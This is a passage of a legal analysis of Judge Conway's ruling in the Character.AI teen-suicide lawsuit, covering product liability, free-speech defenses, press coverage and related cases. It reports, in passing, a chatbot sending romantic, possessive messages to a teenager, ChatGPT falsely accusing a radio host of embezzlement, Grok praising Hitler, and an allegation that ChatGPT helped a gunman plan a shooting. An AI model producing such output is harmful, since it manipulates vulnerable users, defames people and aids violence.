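Conway let the product liability claims proceed only to the extent that they arise from defects in the app. Bambauer, who criticized the speech ruling, still wrote that this analysis "seems correct to me" because it avoids the First Amendment defenses that media companies usually raise. Goldman called the line between defects and expression "illusory". He argued that an app's design is part of its developer's expression, and that nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does.

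The first alleged defect is that the app did not check users' ages. Describing it doesn't require quoting any messages, so it fits well in Conway's category of design. Goldman objected that the First Amendment prohibits mandatory age checks online, at least "until we hear otherwise". In June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks for websites with sexual material that is obscene for minors. Goldman's objection therefore no longer holds as a blanket rule, though the ruling doesn't settle what a state may require of a chatbot app.

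Content still affects the claim, because a missing age check is dangerous only if the app might produce something harmful to a child. Conway answered that the defects had made the harmful conversations possible. Garcia would have had to prove this, which might have been difficult. When Sewell downloaded the app, it was rated for users twelve and up, so a check that enforced the rating would have let him in. A check would have protected him only if the company had also raised the age limit or given minors a different version.

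Garcia's second allegation concerns the characters' human mannerisms, such as stuttering, which Conway also counted as design. One point in favor of Conway's view is that a rule against stuttering would not suppress any particular idea, since a character can stutter about homework or love. But removing the stutter means changing the words on the screen. FIRE quoted a federal judge in Illinois who had rejected a similar distinction in a case about video games. The judge compared it to telling authors not to end chapters on cliffhangers while claiming to leave the book's content alone. CDT and EFF argued that choosing between formal and casual language is itself an expressive decision. When Bambauer endorsed the product ruling, she mentioned the age checks and the controls on indecent content but not the mannerisms, which are much harder to classify.

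The third allegation concerns a character's romantic messages, including one that asked Sewell not to entertain other women's interest in him. These messages belong with the sexual conversations, which Conway classed as content, so they could not support the product claims on their own. But she quoted the message about other women when she allowed the negligence per se claim under Florida's law against online sexual exploitation of children. Goldman doubted that a text conversation could count as simulated sex, a question Conway left open, and that the company had the state of mind the law requires.

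A lawyer could also describe the romantic messages as a design defect by alleging that the company built its characters to keep lonely teenagers talking. Dobson Santiago contrasts a lawnmower with no blade guard, which is defective regardless of what it communicates, with a chatbot built to hold a teenager's attention through intimate language, which is defective because of what it says. He wants courts to ignore the label and ask whether a claim targets the ideas or how the company built the system, though he admits that the answer won't always be clear. Conway's distinction works reasonably well for age checks, but it would still let a plaintiff challenge much of the content by calling it a design defect.

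Goldman also objected to what the ruling could mean for companies that supply AI models to other businesses. Conway had allowed the claim that Google was a component part manufacturer, and he read her discussion as suggesting that any such supplier "could be strictly liable for any harms" caused by a customer's app. He worried that suppliers might respond by keeping their models for their own products, which would concentrate the industry further. He noted that he was not an expert on product liability.

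The order gives suppliers some protection, because one route to liability requires a company to participate substantially in integrating its component into the finished product. Conway contrasted Google's alleged role with that of a firm whose work with Saturn on the design of its car seats was not enough to meet this test. But a supplier is also liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm. Garcia alleged that the LLM was too humanlike, and if that is a defect, a company that merely licenses such a model could face the same claim. Goldman's warning is therefore reasonable, although a plaintiff would still have to prove both the defect and the harm.

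In their brief for Google, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress gave a similar warning about aiding and abetting. They argued that Google had tailored its cloud service only in that Character Technologies picked tools from a standard menu, as any business customer does. If that counted as tailoring, they wrote, plaintiffs could sue Microsoft's cloud business or the payment company Stripe "based solely on how a third party uses their tools". Their argument overlooks the requirement of actual knowledge. A payment company would rarely know as much about the dangers of its customers' products as Google allegedly knew about the dangers of the model behind the app.

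## Whether the ruling was the first of its kind, and what followed

Far more people read news reports and law firm summaries of the ruling than read the 49-page order. These accounts generally reported correctly that the lawsuit could go forward, but they disagreed about whether Conway had settled the speech question.

### How the press and law firms reported it

Tiku and Sands (2025) wrote in the Washington Post that Conway was not ready to rule on the speech argument "at this stage". Brittain, writing for Reuters, quoted her statement that the defendants had not explained why an LLM's words are speech. Both reports match the order.

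The Associated Press was mostly accurate too. Payne wrote that Conway had rejected the speech defense "at least for now", but according to the headline, she rejected "arguments that AI chatbots have free-speech rights". Character Technologies had not made those arguments, because it relied on its users' rights.

Payne made a more important mistake when she wrote that Conway "found" those users have a right to receive the chatbots' "speech". Conway found that the company may assert its users' rights, but she called this right "purported" and wrote on the same page that the defendants "must still demonstrate" that the case involves those rights. If Conway had found that users have a right to receive the output, the company would have won the point it lost.

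Courthouse News was wrong in the article as well as the headline. The article's first sentence says the company "cannot use a free speech defense", though Conway had left the company free to raise that defense again. The article quotes her statement that she was not prepared to hold that the output is speech, but joins it to a passage from two pages earlier without marking the gap. The omitted text includes the sentence just before that statement, in which Conway limited her view to "this stage of the litigation".

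Maruccia reported in *Judge rules AI chatbot in teen suicide case is not protected*, an article for the technology site TechSpot, that "free speech protections cannot apply to a chatbot". Conway's footnote about the talking cat case partly supports this, but it doesn't answer the company's argument about its users. Maruccia also wrote that Conway had denied Garcia the opportunity to sue Alphabet, but Garcia had dropped Alphabet from the suit herself.

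On 3 June the website Dataconomy repeated TechSpot's account. *Court rules AI chatbot speech is not protected by First Amendment* (Çıtak, 2025) reported that a court had ruled "AI-generated messages" unprotected. Two weeks earlier, Judge Conway had declined to decide that question for one app, and the article presented her decision as a rule about all AI writing.

The law firms were usually more careful. The headline of Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) makes the ruling sound as final as TechSpot's does, but the summary below it correctly says the court declined "at this stage" to treat the output as protected speech. Mintz (2025) quoted Conway accurately but wrongly added that the defendants could refile their motion within 90 days. Only the two founders could refile, and they could do so only after the 90 days had passed and only to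 contest the court's jurisdiction over them.

Some writers supplied reasons that Conway had not given. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected By The First Amendment?* (2025) correctly notes that she did not decide whether the output is speech. It then explains her doubts by saying that humans speak through video game characters, whereas chatbots do not communicate in a similar way. Conway never drew that contrast, and it doesn't fit the defendants' example of game characters that no player controls. Harrison Dupré wrote in Futurism's *Judge Slaps Down Attempt to Throw Out Lawsuit* that speech "hinges on intent", a requirement Conway did not adopt.

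### In what sense it was first

The phrase "first-of-its-kind ruling" comes from Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025), published on the day of the ruling. The phrase introduced a sentence about the tort claims Conway had allowed, not about speech. In a version published the next morning under the same title, Bloomberg Law described "a novel case" about what counts as a design defect in consumer AI products. Harrison Dupré used "first-of-its-kind" for the lawsuit. MLex was more cautious, calling the case "one of the first" to look closely at whether chatbots' words are protected speech.

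The ruling can most safely be called the first in the lawsuits over chatbots' harm to young people. Bloomberg Government counted six such suits by October 2025 and described Conway's decision as the first ruling in any of them. Character Technologies' motion to dismiss was also the first by any defendant in those suits.

Conway was not the first judge to let a lawsuit over a chatbot's words go forward. In January 2024, Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia state court refused to dismiss radio host Mark Walters's defamation suit against OpenAI. According to Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host*, she did so in a single page "without much explanation". Conway gave reasons, which made her order far more useful to other lawyers.

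She also seems to have been the first judge to question whether an LLM's output is speech. Meetali Jain, Garcia's lawyer, told ABC7 News that no court had considered the question before. TLPC, the Colorado clinic that supported Garcia, announced that it had filed a brief in the first US case on the First Amendment and generative AI. On its case page, FIRE calls the lawsuit "a case of first impression", meaning one that raises a question no court has decided. FIRE's agreement is the best evidence of the three, because FIRE wanted Conway's ruling reversed and an earlier decision the other way would have helped its argument.

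Justice Barrett raised a question about AI before Conway's ruling, but it concerned the removal of posts. So Bergman was probably right to call Conway's decision a first, though he misdescribed what she decided.

Conway had more case law to draw on for product liability. Besides the Florida decision about Lyft's app, the order cites a 2023 federal decision in California that let users bring product claims over the way social media platforms function. The closest example, from her own district in 2024, concerned the dating app Grindr. The plaintiff blamed Grindr for choosing not to use age detection tools, much as Garcia blamed Character Technologies. That example is weak authority, though, because it was only a recommendation to the judge in the case, and Conway noted that the parties ended the lawsuit before the judge adopted it.

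Conway's new step was to apply this reasoning to an app whose main function is to generate text. She wrote that Character.AI "is a product" for the purposes of Garcia's product claims, so far as they arise from defects in the app. *The Listener's First Amendment*, the student article, understates this when it says that she treated Character.AI as a product "without holding that it is one".

### The Georgia decision

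Davis+Gilbert contrasted Conway's doubts with Walters's case, in which it thought the Georgia court "seemed to suggest" that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. Cason issued her final decision in that case on 19 May 2025, the day before Conway signed her order, this time ruling for OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) described the case as apparently the first lawsuit to allege that a chatbot had defamed someone.

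A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT falsely replied that the suit accused Walters of embezzling from the foundation. The journalist doubted the answer and knew within 90 minutes that it was false.

Goldman explains in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Walters lost for three separate reasons. First, a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because the journalist knew that ChatGPT invents things and had seen OpenAI's warnings. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. Third, he had admitted that he suffered no actual damages.

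The First Amendment is relevant mainly to the second reason. Cason treated Walters as a public figure, and the Supreme Court requires public figures who sue for defamation to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. The Court created that rule to protect speech, so applying it to ChatGPT's answer makes most sense if the answer is speech. Davis+Gilbert probably had this in mind, and "seemed to suggest" is about as strong a claim as the ruling supports. Applying the rule does not decide whether output is speech, and Walters would have lost even without the rule.

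The two cases had also reached different stages. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) notes that Cason granted summary judgment, which a judge does when the evidence the parties have gathered leaves nothing for a trial to decide. OpenAI's expert had testified about the company's work to reduce errors, and Walters did not try to rebut that testimony, whereas Conway had only Garcia's allegations to consider.

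The two decisions differ more clearly on negligence. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would make false statements. Cason answered that on this theory a developer, however careful, "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all". She objected that this would be strict liability, not negligence. Conway accepted that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing Character.AI, and Garcia's claims included strict liability.

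Even so, the two rulings are compatible. Conway decided only that the defendants had a duty to take precautions. To win her negligence claim, Garcia would still have had to prove that they had not taken enough. Cason was applying a standard from defamation law, based on what a reasonable publisher would have done.

Wilson Sonsini (2025), one of OpenAI's law firms, called Cason's decision "precedent-setting" a day after Bergman used nearly the same phrase about Conway's. Both decisions came from trial courts, whose rulings do not bind other courts.

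### Who has used the order since

A federal trial judge must follow the US Supreme Court and the appeals court for the region. For Conway, that is the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama. She must also follow the Florida Supreme Court on questions of Florida law. No judge has to follow another trial judge's ruling, even one from the same court, so trial courts can disagree. In her order, Conway cited two California trial courts that had reached different results in the same year on whether social media platforms are products.

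Lyrissa Barnett Lidsky, a University of Florida law professor who studies the First Amendment and AI, told Payne that the order made the lawsuit "a potential test case for some broader issues involving AI". Lawyers bring a test case to get a ruling that will govern later cases. That usually takes an appeal, and the settlement ended any chance of one. Lidsky also warned of "the dangers of entrusting our emotional and mental health to AI companies".

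Other judges may still follow Conway's order if it persuades them, but it is unclear whether any has done so on the speech question. She based that part of the order largely on what the defendants had failed to explain, so another company can supply the explanation and argue that her reasoning doesn't apply to it.

AI companies have continued to raise the First Amendment as a defense. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) describes two later examples. In one, from November 2025, OpenAI raised it in its answer to a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. An answer is a defendant's response to the complaint and lists its defenses, so this filing doesn't show whether a court would accept the argument.

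The second example is a complaint that Elon Musk's company xAI filed in a Colorado federal court in spring 2026. It argued that every choice in building its chatbot Grok is an expressive act and that Grok's output is protected speech. This answers Conway more directly than Character Technologies did, because it identifies someone expressing something. The argument may also be awkward for xAI. Stanger and Schneier point out that when Grok praised Hitler in 2025, the company blamed a code update that it said was independent of the model.

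Stanger and Schneier, who argue that only humans have rights, use Conway's order as their opening example. They write that she "accepted neither" the speech argument nor the claim that the app was a service. Their description is fair, and better than most headlines from the week of the ruling.

The same defense has come up in litigation over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported that OpenAI had asked a federal court to dismiss a woman's lawsuit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. In October 2026, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported that a woman whose husband died in the attack had told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect the company from her suit. She says ChatGPT helped the gunman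 plan the attack.

Conway's order could help plaintiffs in such a case on both speech and negligence. On negligence, they would do better to cite the Florida Supreme Court decision she applied, because Florida's courts have to follow it. A judge could agree with everything Conway wrote and still dismiss the case, because Garcia alleged that the defendants knew their app was dangerous to users like her son, which is different from foreseeing that a user would shoot other people.

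Two other rulings in lawsuits against OpenAI were decided on procedural grounds. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he did so because related cases in state court would not resolve all the claims. Like Conway, he let the case proceed, but for unrelated reasons.

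In September, a federal judge returned Florida's consumer-protection suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The state's lawyers might cite Conway's ruling there, because she let Garcia's claim under Florida's deceptive trade practices law go forward, but the state judge would be free to disagree with her.

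Advocates have also cited the order to lawmakers, as Garcia did in a footnote to her written Senate testimony in September 2025. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* calls it "a significant precedent" that shows other courts such claims can survive an early challenge. The point about early challenges is reasonable. But the Center, which advised Garcia's lawyers, also says the ruling "pierced the corporate veil" by keeping the founders in the case. Conway had only given Garcia time to look for evidence that might justify piercing it.

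The Center adds that seven states introduced bills on chatbots in their 2025 sessions and credits lawsuits like Garcia's. The lawsuits are a more plausible cause than the ruling, since many state legislatures finish most of their work by early summer. In October 2025 California adopted a law requiring chatbot operators to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and to limit the sexually explicit material that minors see. These rules address some of the harms Garcia alleged, but a legislature can adopt them without deciding whether a chatbot is a product.

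Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, that comes closer to Conway's reasoning. It would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims of chatbot harms sue developers. If it passed, plaintiffs would no longer need to cite her order against the objection that a chatbot is a service rather than a product. They would still face the First Amendment defense, which Congress cannot remove by statute.
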